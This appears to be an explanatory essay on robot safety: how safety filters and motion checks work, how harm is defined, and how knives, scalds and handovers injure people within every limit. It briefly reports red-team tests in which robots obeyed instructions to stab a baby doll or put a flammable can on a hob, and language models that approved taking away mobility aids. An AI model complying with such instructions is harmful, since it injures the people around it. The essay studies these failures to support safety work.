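# Robot harm that passes every motion check

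## How a robot's movements are checked before they are carried out

Before a robot arm moves, and again while it moves, software tests the movement against physical limits on how close the arm comes to a wall or a person, how fast it travels, how hard it presses and how far each joint bends. A test of this kind is a motion check. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits as the main concern of robot safety until foundation models came into robotics. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then put to many uses. They let people give a robot open-ended tasks in ordinary language, and household tasks can involve boiling water and blades. A robot can scald a guest or start a fire through a series of movements that each stay within every limit.

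A hypothetical kitchen robot has one seven-jointed arm on a wheeled base. A kettle, a knife and a stove are within its reach, and its owner tells it to make tea for a visitor.

### From the instruction to the motors

The words go first to the planner, the part of the software that decides what to do next. Today the planner is often a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the data sheet for one such planner, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. The planner can therefore move the robot only by writing instructions for another model.

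*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes how a robot handles a request to pack a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then issues steps such as packing the rain jacket. A second model divides each step into actions that last a few seconds, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and sometimes further into primitive motions such as closing the gripper. The models would divide the tea request in much the same way, into filling the kettle, setting it on the stove, lighting the burner, pouring, and carrying the cup over. After each step, the planner judges from the camera images whether the step succeeded before it issues the next. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), such sequences last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

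The planner has more information than any other layer. It has the request, a view of the room and the visitor, and whatever it learned in training about tea and scalds. How much it learned is an empirical question. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built a benchmark around everyday facts of this sort in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, for example that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee.

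The second model is the policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot senses to its next movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists the model's inputs as text, images and the robot's readings of its own joints, and its outputs as numbers. In the kitchen, the policy receives "pick up the kettle" and a picture of the kettle, and produces joint movements. It can do this without being told why the kettle is being picked up or who the tea is for.

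Those numbers then go to the safety filter, which passes a commanded movement if it keeps the robot in a safe condition and otherwise changes the command as little as possible. The filter receives only the proposed command and a short list of measured quantities, not the owner's sentence or the planner's step. The motor controllers below it receive even less information, only a target for each joint and a reading of where the joint is.

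Developers have kept this division in the newest systems. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest robot model on 10 November 2026. The model still pairs a planning model with a movement model, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. It runs on cloud servers, and the added delay makes it poorly suited to last-moment collision checks. For the on-device policy, Google DeepMind recommends a reasoning model above it to handle hazards that depend on meaning, low-level controllers below it to handle collision, balance and force, and safety mechanisms built into the hardware.

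### State, failure set and safe set

A filter works from a list of quantities called the state. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines the state as a set of variables sufficient to describe the robot and its surroundings and to predict how they will behave. For the kitchen arm, it might consist of seven joint angles, seven joint speeds and the distances to the nearest obstacles.

The designer then declares some states unacceptable, and these form the failure set, F. For example, F includes any state in which the gripper overlaps the tiled wall.

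A robot can be outside the failure set F and still be bound to enter it, whatever it does next. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not yet hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A safe set therefore contains no failure states, and from every state in it the robot can act in a way that keeps it in the set for good. Safe sets are easy to find if the robot doesn't have to be useful, since an arm that never moves stays free of collisions. Designers want a large safe set, ideally the maximal one, which contains every state from which the robot can still avoid failure.

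### The value function

One formula picks out that maximal set. Let l(s) be the margin in state s: positive outside the failure set, negative inside it, and usually just the distance to the nearest failure. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The safety value function, in the form that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use, is

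V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as it can. It is defined recursively as the smaller of the current margin and the best value of V obtainable at the next step. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

Some invented figures show the difference between l and V. The gripper is 10 centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and the arm can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres. The margin l is +0.10 because the gripper is still 10 centimetres from the wall. V is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 because, even with full braking, the gripper needs 15 centimetres more than it has. At 40 centimetres from the wall, with the same speed and brakes, V would be +0.15.

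A filter can use V directly, allowing the policy's command if the next state has a value of zero or more and otherwise substituting the action with the highest value. Hsu and colleagues call this kind of filter least restrictive because it overrides only the commands that would take the robot out of the maximal safe set. Their version also assumes the worst disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a worn motor, at every step.

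The computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. The kitchen arm has fourteen, not counting obstacles. A switching filter can also make the arm jerk near the boundary, because the policy repeatedly commands outward motion and the filter overrides it.

### Control barrier functions and the nearest permitted command

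Many designers therefore settle for a smaller safe set and a smoother filter. They choose a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the set they want to protect, and they limit how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state in the set, the robot has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that α is often a constant times h.

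The filter then solves a small optimisation at every control cycle. Writing u_task for the policy's command and u for the command that goes to the motors, it picks the u that

minimises ‖u − u_task‖² subject to rate of change of h under u ≥ −α(h)

The filter intervenes minimally by choosing the permitted command nearest to the policy's command. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, finding that nearest command is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

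In the tiled wall example, suppose that the filter controls the gripper's velocity directly, that h is the distance to the wall minus a 5-centimetre stand-off, and that α(h) = 2h per second. At 15 centimetres from the wall, h is 0.10 metres, so the gripper may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The policy outputs a velocity of 0.5 metres per second towards the wall and 0.3 along it. The filter reduces the first to 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged, because moving along the wall doesn't affect h.

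The guarantee, as stated in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), is that a state that starts in the safe set stays there for all later time. Two problems can prevent it from holding in practice. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) that the quadratic program may have no solution when the safety condition requires more than the motors can deliver, such as harder braking than the arm is capable of. Finding a valid h is also an open research problem for complicated robots, according to Hsu and colleagues.

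They also point out that engineers like filters because they can build one without knowing the task. The same filter can work for both making tea and washing up, and whoever trains the policy can leave safety to the filter. However, the guarantee covers only a specified class of failures under stated operating conditions. The kitchen robot's filter accounts for boiling water only if someone has included it in the state and the failure set. The theory permits that, but Nakamura and colleagues observe that in practice the method has mostly been used with hand-written collision constraints. Some recent filters use the meaning of objects to try to widen the failure set.

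### What the motion checks measure

A collision check measures the distance between the robot's shape and the shapes around it. Software can run it over a whole path before the arm moves, or at every control cycle. Nakamura and colleagues test their filter on a textbook case in which a vehicle drives at a constant 1 metre per second, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. Whether the vehicle has hit the obstacle depends only on its position, but whether it can still avoid the obstacle also depends on its heading. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a vehicle aimed at the obstacle's centre has to start turning about half a metre before the edge. A good collision check covers the positions and headings from which the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, as well as the obstacle itself.

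Speed-and-distance checks measure the gap between a person and the robot and how fast it could close, and they slow or stop the robot when the gap gets too small. The gap has to cover the distance the person and the robot travel while the robot reacts and brakes. If a visitor walks at 1.5 metres per second towards an arm that moves at 0.5 and needs 0.4 seconds to stop, a cautious minimum gap is 0.8 metres. Parada describes stopping safely when someone comes too close as a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work alongside people. Learned models now do some of this work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* repeats Google's own figure of a 43% gain in safe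 task completion around people. Learned stops don't replace certified ones, however. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the models' stopping behaviour as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the data sheet for the ER 2 planner prohibits safety-critical uses.

Force checks apply once the robot makes contact with something. Sensors in the wrist or joints measure the force between the arm and whatever it touches, and the controller caps that force or makes the arm yield. Kim and colleagues list force and impedance control (impedance is how stiffly the arm resists a push) among the usual physical specifications, along with collision avoidance and joint limits. When the kitchen robot lifts the kettle, the sensors register the same weight whether the water is cold or boiling.

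A designer can combine several of these checks in one filter by defining l(s) as the smallest of their margins. The robot then counts as failing as soon as any margin goes below zero.

### Within-limits harm and its three sources

Suppose the kitchen robot boils the water, carries the kettle across the room at a modest speed, keeps well clear of everyone, and sets it down gently at the edge of a low table. A minute later, the visitor's toddler pulls the kettle over. The arm hit nobody, and its speed and force stayed well below their limits. This is an example of within-limits harm, which is injury or damage caused by a sequence of movements that each passed every motion check.

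A robot arm can put the same kettle on the same table for different reasons, and a log of its movements would look identical in each case.

A robot may have put an object in a dangerous place because someone who wanted a child to get hurt told it to. In that case, the planner failed by complying with a harmful instruction. The Romanian news report *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, from Știrile ProTV, describes tests by Robocurve in which robots tried to stab a baby doll with a knife and put a can of something flammable on a hob. In one test, the robot was told to stab whichever object was not the bread, and the doll lay beside a baguette. The robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images. The account is second-hand and the percentages depend on where the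 threshold lies, but the increase suggests that harmful instructions are more dangerous when the robot cannot see clearly. Developers have begun to measure how well robots resist such instructions. UA.News reports that Google DeepMind released 1,500 prompts that try to persuade a robot to do something dangerous. By the company's own count, its ER 2 planner stayed safe 73.5% of the time, and a system that used the larger Gemini 4 Argon model stayed safe 98.8% of the time.

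The planner can also make an honest mistake when the request is innocent. It might take the kettle for an empty one or miss the toddler behind the sofa. The goal is the one the owner wanted, but the planner's picture of the world is false or incomplete. Kim and colleagues list several such mistakes for household robots, including throwing away things the owner meant to keep, putting a hot pan on wood, and assuming a shut drawer is open.

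The remaining possibility is that the planner pursues a wrong goal. Suppose its developers trained it to serve tea in as few seconds as possible, and the low table is the nearest surface. The developers made an error when they left burns out of the score, but the planner may have all its facts right, including the toddler's presence and the water's temperature. If a planner had put the kettle there by mistake, learning that a child was within reach of the table would make it choose another place. The same information would not change this planner's choice, because nothing in its score depends on the child.

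## What counts as harm when no limit has been broken

Suppose a robot arm sets a hot kettle on a low table, and a minute after the arm stops, a toddler pulls the kettle off and is burned. The burn is clearly harm, but it is less clear that the robot caused it, since the arm was still and the child pulled the kettle. A usable definition has to refer to both what happens to people and what would have happened to them otherwise.

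### Accidents in which nothing fails

In engineering, a component fails when it does not meet its requirements. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that many accidents in complex systems involve no such failure. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its legs during descent, the movement produced stray signals, which was normal. The software treated these signals as contact with the ground, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

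The tea robot is built in much the same way. The policy moved the kettle where the planner sent it, the filter kept the arm away from the wall and the visitor, and the planner got the tea served. Whether the planner failed depends on whether anyone had required it to keep hot water away from children. Leveson points out that there can be no failure without requirements, specified or assumed. A planner that takes open-ended requests in ordinary language is likely to have few written requirements about kettles.

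A hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss if other circumstances turn out badly. In the Zeebrugge disaster, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with her bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A sister ship had the same hazard a few years earlier, when she sailed from Dover with her bow doors open, but she arrived without incident. The *Herald* was also moving fast in shallow water, and her car deck had no dividers to stop water from running to one side. Leveson says that the people who planned the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each decided sensibly on the information they had. But the crewman responsible for shutting the doors was asleep, so arguably somebody did fail, and the lander is a clearer example of harm without a failure.

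A constraint violation means crossing a limit that someone has set. An arm that slightly exceeds its speed limit in an empty room violates a constraint and harms nobody. Leveson uses "constraint" more broadly, for any restriction on how a system may achieve its purpose, such as a chemical plant's duty not to poison its neighbours. Not scalding visitors is a constraint on making tea in her sense, but the motion checks don't include it.

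A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter found Leveson's new techniques quite similar to the conventional ones she criticises. That criticism is about novelty and doesn't affect the distinction between failing and harming. A bigger problem here is that she defines an accident as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss, which excludes a burn that somebody instructed the robot to cause.

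Robotics researchers have also widened what they count as a safety problem. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) include doing things in the wrong order and misunderstanding the goal, and they warn that a robot can look competent at each step while risk builds up. They list physical harm and violating a specified constraint as separate things to prevent, but they don't define harm.

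### Worse off than under a stated alternative

The most widely accepted definition among philosophers is counterfactual: an action harms a person if, on balance, she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a number. They compare the action with a specified default action, because doing nothing is not always the sensible comparison. Let a be the action, x the circumstances, y the outcome, ā the default action, and U the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. For a finite list of outcomes, the harm is

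h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

y* runs over the outcomes that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Because of the max, only outcomes better than the actual one count towards the harm.

Their medical example shows why outcome statistics are not enough to measure harm. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so its survival rate is the same. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 does harm, because it kills some patients who would have recovered without it. If the allergy is independent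 of the disease, these patients make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients.

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility, minus the default's, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. They propose subtracting λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ sets how much extra weight it gets. This correction can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole fitted to trial data, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by 2%.

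Penalising risk is not a substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has money in the stock market, and her AI assistant can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. Instead, it increases, reduces or cancels her investment, because its objective treats losses caused by the market the same as losses caused by the assistant.

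### What the theorem on factual objectives establishes

Richens and colleagues also prove a limit on agents that make no such comparisons. They call an objective factual if it is the expected value of some function of the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Ordinary rewards, cost functions and learned models of human feedback all have this form. An action is strictly harmful if another available action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They show that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions would make maximizing it strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

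Suppose the tea robot's developers deduct points whenever it leaves a kettle on the low table. The family then puts a gate around that table, and the toddler learns to climb onto the worktop. The deduction now encourages the robot to put the kettle where the child can reach it. More training with the same score would not help, because the robot would still lose points for the wrong location.

The theorem assumes that the person's utility depends on outcomes and not only on the choice of action. Specifically, among the default action and two others, the best outcome of each must be better than the worst outcome of any other. (When the objective is the person's own utility, one other action is enough.) The theorem also assumes a single agent taking a single action, with no hidden factors that influence both the action and the outcome. Applying the result to a robot would require treating a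 whole plan as one action.

The paper proves that at least one harmful distributional shift exists for each objective, but it doesn't estimate how likely that shift is in a real kitchen. Its abstract, which describes standard algorithms as guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after distributional shifts, could be read as claiming more. An objective counts as strictly harmful if just one of its top-scoring policies is harmful, so a tie like the one between the two treatments is enough. The theorem concerns the quantity that the agent maximises, so a planner trained on a factual objective may still answer a what-if question correctly.

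### Causing an outcome below a default level

The simple comparison gives an odd answer when a second threat would have caused the same loss. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off for Alice's theft, so it counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along selected causal paths. In this case, they ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve.

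Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build causation into the definition instead. Their baseline is a level of well-being, the default utility d, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions, and it strictly harms her if it also meets H3:

- H1: the actual outcome has a utility below d.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
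- H3: the same alternative would not in fact have led to anything worse.

To test for causation in H2, one replaces the action with the alternative, keeps chosen other facts as they actually were, and checks whether the outcome changes. In the golf club case, one keeps fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice had not stolen them, so Alice harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) bases a numerical measure on the same test.

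Their main example is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car, with d = 1. If we hold fixed that he did not hit the other car, he would have been unhurt without the swerve. H1 and H2 are satisfied, so the car harmed him. H3 is not, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict therefore depends on which options the model includes as well as on d.

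Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine and sets off a rare allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor counts as having done no harm, which seems wrong. They also object that modellers can tailor the result by choosing causal paths freely. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that "no treatment" is the natural default for the allergic patient. That answer is fair, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever picks the default. Neither side offers a general method for choosing its baseline.

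Richens and colleagues imagine an officer watching a soldier drown. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so on the causal account the officer harmed the soldier. The account can also miss harm. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve then gives him the same amount out of pity, Bob is back at his default utility, so H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless.

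The causal definition is also hard to check, because it requires searching through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that this search is intractable in general, but they expect the models to be small in practice. However, a robot that can put a kettle down anywhere on a worktop already has a continuous range of alternatives. The counterfactual measure looks more useful to a planner comparing options in advance, provided the planner has a causal model of the household. The causal definition seems better suited to an investigator working out afterwards which of several acts did the damage.

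### Five routes from a permitted movement to an injury

Both definitions apply to harm that occurs within the limits, however it happens. It helps to sort the cases by what lies between the robot's movement and the injury.

| Route | How the injury comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Through an object | Something the robot carries, pours or hands over does the damage | Boiling water lands on a hand |
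| Through a changed place | The robot leaves the surroundings more dangerous than before | A stool stands in a dark corridor |
| Through another person's later act | Somebody pulls, uses or picks up what the robot left | The toddler pulls the kettle over |
| Through delay | The danger grows after the robot has finished | Cooked chicken stands in a warm room all day |
| Through omission | The robot leaves out something that people rely on it to do | A burner stays lit under an empty pan |

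Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the plainest example of the first route, a pouring kettle whose tilt, flow and path are the same whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand. This injury can happen while the arm is still moving. On the other routes, the arm may have been off for hours when someone is hurt, and an omission may involve no movement to check. The routes can also combine, as when the kettle on the low table injures the toddler through an object, a changed place and a later act at once.

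### Four cases and their baselines

The robot fries onions and leaves the pan on the stove with its handle sticking out over the edge. The handle is only a hazard if nobody touches it. Suppose a child would pull it on one evening in 500, and the burn would lower her utility by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with turning the handle inwards, leaving it out has an expected harm of 0.5/500 = 0.001 per evening. The counterfactual account thus quantifies the hazard before anyone is hurt, and a planner could weigh this expected harm against the second it takes to turn the handle.

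Expected harm depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what the owner would have done, and the owner always leaves the handle out, a robot that does the same has an expected harm of zero, since the child would have run the same risk. A developer who uses careless people as the baseline will therefore rate an equally careless robot as harmless.

In the next case, the robot sets a box down on a dark stair and a resident trips over it. She would not have fallen if the robot had left the box in the hall, or if the landlord had replaced the light bulb. Measured against those defaults, the robot and the landlord each did the full amount of harm, so the total is twice the injury. The formula can therefore show that both contributed, but it can't divide the compensation between them.

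Suppose somebody else left the box there and the robot rolled past it. If the default is "do nothing", the robot's action matches the default, so the harm is zero. If the owner bought the robot to keep the stairs clear, the natural default is to move the box, and the robot did the full harm. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a waiter who gets no tip. He is harmed in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Whether there is harm depends on what people are entitled to expect, and that is still unsettled for household robots.

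In the third case, a robot told to tidy up gently moves an old man's crutch to a cupboard while he sits in an armchair. Language models have approved plans to take mobility aids away from their users. The man may fall while trying to walk without the crutch, or he may sit there for three hours, unable to reach the toilet or the telephone. If U records only injuries, those three hours don't count as harm, so the choice of utility matters as much as the choice of baseline. The sensible default is to leave the crutch alone. Compared with that default, the robot harmed him whether he fell or stayed seated, as long as U includes his freedom to move. If the developers take "follow the instruction to tidy" as the default, the robot's action no longer counts as harm, as with the doctor who followed the guidelines. On the causal account, setting d at the well-being of a man who can get about his own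 home is enough to count the action as harm.

In the last case, an adult asks the robot for a knife, the robot hands it to her, and she cuts her thumb. If the default is to refuse, the counterfactual verdict depends on what she would have done if the robot had refused. The harm is zero if she would have fetched the same knife from the drawer and cut herself anyway, but the robot did the full harm if she cannot leave her bed.

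The causal account is stricter. It allows us to hold fixed the fact that she did not fetch the knife herself, in which case she would not have been cut without the robot's help. With d set at an uncut thumb, H1 and H2 are satisfied. H3 is also satisfied, because a refusal would have left her no worse off than she is now. The robot therefore strictly harmed her by giving her what she asked for, even though she could have walked to the drawer. That is hard to accept, and it supports the complaint by Richens and colleagues that the causal definition counts too many acts as harm. Lowering d to allow for the occasional kitchen cut would avoid this verdict, but then the robot could inflict a cut of the same size without counting as harming her.

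Neither formula has a term for consent. A woman who cannot leave her bed has as much right to peel an apple with a knife as one who can, so a designer who wants the robot to serve both might make "hand over what a competent adult asks for" the default. The counterfactual harm of handing over the knife is then zero in both cases. It is also zero if the woman asking has just said that she wants the knife to stab her husband, unless the default makes an exception when the robot has heard such a statement.

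## Injury from what the robot carries, pours and hands over

A bare robot arm hurts people mainly by hitting or squeezing them, and speed limits protect fairly well against impact injuries. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, describes their group's crash tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), in which industrial arms struck a mock-up of a dummy's head. The impact of a 2,350-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres per second still fell in the lowest injury band of Europe's car-safety ratings. Above a certain mass, extra weight made almost no difference, and speed was the main factor. Their simulations indicated greater danger to faces, where most bones could break at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, and to people trapped against something solid.

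A designer can estimate the worst injury from a blunt arm reasonably well from the arm's speed and mass and whether a wall could trap the person. That estimate is of little use when the gripper holds a knife or a full kettle.

### The same force over a smaller area

Pressure is force divided by the area over which it acts, P = F/A. Suppose the kitchen arm presses on someone's forearm with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. If a rounded part of the casing touches 1 square centimetre of skin, the pressure is

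10 N / 0.0001 m² = 100,000 Pa = 0.1 MPa

If the arm presses with the tip of a blade, and the tip touches 0.1 square millimetres, the pressure is

10 N / 0.0000001 m² = 100,000,000 Pa = 100 MPa

The second pressure is a thousand times the first, but the force sensor in the wrist reads 10 newtons both times.

Pressure is only a rough guide to whether skin breaks, because skin dents and wraps around a point, which enlarges the contact area. Haddadin and colleagues recommend using penetration force for knives instead. In the forensic tests they cite, the mean penetration force was 76.5 newtons for bare skin and 173.2 newtons through three layers of ordinary clothing. The drop tests in *How sharp is sharp?* showed that the radius of a kitchen knife's tip affects how well it penetrates a good deal, so no single force limit is right for every knife.

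The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, allowed an arm to work near people if it met any one of three conditions: a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second, a dynamic power of at most 80 watts, or a static force of at most 150 newtons. The force limit was too high to protect people from a knife held by the robot, because it is nearly twice the mean force needed to push a knife through bare skin.

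### Stabbing tests at DLR

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues at DLR later tested robot-held sharp tools on biological tissue, and tried out countermeasures, in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011). The tools were a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. The engineers glued each one into a rigid mounting so that no give in the handle would soften the blow. The arm was DLR's own 14-kilogram lightweight model, which has a torque sensor in every joint.

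In the first test, the arm drove the kitchen knife at 0.25 metres per second towards a goal 8 centimetres inside a block of silicone. With no collision reaction, the blade went in 35 millimetres and the contact force reached 220 newtons. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, the blade stopped there only because of a mechanism that protects the arm itself, and the depth is enough to reach the heart through the chest. The force was well over the standard's 150-newton limit, but the motion still complied because the standard required only one of its conditions to be met, and the speed met the first.

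The low speed helped so little because a speed limit caps only the energy that the arm brings to the collision, and the motors can add more after contact. Even if all 14 kilograms of the arm had been moving at 0.25 metres per second, its kinetic energy would have been ½ × 14 × 0.25² = 0.44 joules. Pushing a blade in 35 millimetres against a force that rises steadily to 220 newtons takes about ½ × 220 × 0.035 = 3.9 joules, almost nine times as much. The motors must have supplied the rest as the controller kept driving the arm towards a target position inside the block.

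Collision detection deals with that part of the problem by stopping the arm and letting it go slack when the joint sensors register an unexpected torque. With detection on, the kitchen knife went less than a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) into the silicone, Live Science reports. The group then stabbed and cut a dead pig's leg, since pig flesh resembles human flesh. Without detection, many of the wounds were deep enough to be deadly. Softpedia's *Experts Teach Robots to Wield Knives* gives depths of 1 millimetre for stabs and zero for cuts with detection on. Its depths deserve some caution, because it also says that every test ran at about 0.64 metres per second, which conflicts with the silicone test and with the speed Live Science gives for the final trial.

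In that final trial, Haddadin held his arm out above a table and let the robot stab at it with detection on. The fastest stab, at 0.75 metres per second, scratched his skin. The trial had only one volunteer, who had designed the system, and nothing behind his arm stopped it from giving way.

Detection works for knives, even though the same group found that no detection mechanism is fast enough to soften a hard blow to the head. The force of a blow against bone peaks almost at once, whereas a blade moving at 0.25 metres per second needs at least 0.14 seconds to travel 35 millimetres through soft tissue. That is long enough for the arm to react, but at higher speeds it has less time.

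The method also works only when the robot has no reason to push. A robot slicing a tomato has to press through resistance, and Live Science notes that the system cannot tell this intended cutting from contact it should avoid. To let the robot cook, a developer would have to raise the detection threshold or switch detection off while the robot is using the knife. The researchers suggested adding cameras to track people nearby. Collision detection also cannot prevent injuries in which the arm touches nobody.

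### Scalds

Heat damages skin according to both its temperature and how long it lasts. Moritz and Henriques established the relation in 1947 with experiments on pigs and human volunteers, in their *Studies of Thermal Injury*. At a skin surface temperature of 44 °C, irreversible damage took about six hours. Between 44 °C and 51 °C, each extra degree roughly halved the time:

t(T) ≈ 6 hours × 2^−(T − 44)

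At 49 °C, for example, the time is 6 hours divided by 32, or about 11 minutes. Above 51 °C, the formula gives times that are too short, because heat takes time to travel from the surface to the living cells underneath. Even so, at 70 °C, less than a second was enough to kill the full thickness of the epidermis, the skin's outer layer.

For third-degree burns, which destroy the whole depth of the skin, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives these figures for adults in its advice on hot tap water:

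| Water temperature | Time to a third-degree burn |
|---|---|
| 49 °C (120 °F) | 5 minutes |
| 54 °C (130 °F) | 30 seconds |
| 60 °C (140 °F) | 6 seconds |
| 66 °C (150 °F) | 2 seconds |

Cafés often serve tea and coffee at 70 °C or more, and water from a freshly boiled kettle is hotter. Children have thinner skin than adults and burn faster.

Suppose the kitchen robot pours the visitor's tea at the table. It holds the kettle steady 20 centimetres above the cup and tilts it slowly, so that no part of the arm moves faster than 5 centimetres per second. The visitor reaches for the sugar, and her hand passes under the spout. In one second, 50 millilitres of water at 90 °C land on her wrist and soak into her sleeve. The arm has not touched her, and its force sensors have registered only the expected drop in the kettle's weight. The burn figures show that there is little time to correct the mistake.

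The water falls 20 centimetres and reaches about 2 metres per second, forty times the speed of the arm, but its heat does the damage. In cooling from 90 °C to 50 °C, 50 grams of water release 50 × 4.19 × 40 ≈ 8,400 joules of heat. The DLR arm carried at most 0.44 joules of kinetic energy in the silicone test. Much of the heat goes into the sleeve, the table and the air, and water runs off bare skin quickly. But a wet sleeve holds the water against the wrist, and at these temperatures a second or two is enough for a deep burn.

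A strict distance check might make things worse. If it detects the visitor's hand close to the arm and triggers an ordinary protective stop, the motors hold the arm in place with the kettle still tilted, and the water keeps flowing. The safe response is to tip the kettle back, which means moving near a person when the check requires the arm to stay still.

Carrying can cause a spill too, because a speed limit doesn't limit acceleration. When a mug accelerates sideways at a, the liquid's surface tilts to a slope of a/g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. In a mug 8 centimetres across, filled to 1 centimetre below the rim, the liquid reaches the rim at a slope of 1/4, which takes an acceleration of 2.45 metres per second squared. An arm that goes from rest to a slow 0.25 metres per second in a tenth of a second slightly exceeds that. This is a static estimate. A very short push may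 end before the liquid tilts that far, and repeated small pushes near the liquid's natural sloshing frequency can build up a wave that spills at lower accelerations.

### Handing an object to a person

To hand over an object, a robot has to bring it close to a person and then let go of it. A safety designer would normally want to prevent both actions.

In a handover, the arm first carries the mug within the visitor's reach, and any check on the distance between them has to allow this. Barez recommends zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These would keep a blade away from a face, but a robot that obeyed them everywhere could only set things down for people to pick up. A slip also does more harm if the arm stops above the visitor's lap, where the tea burns her thighs, than if it stops above the table, where the spill only has to be mopped up.

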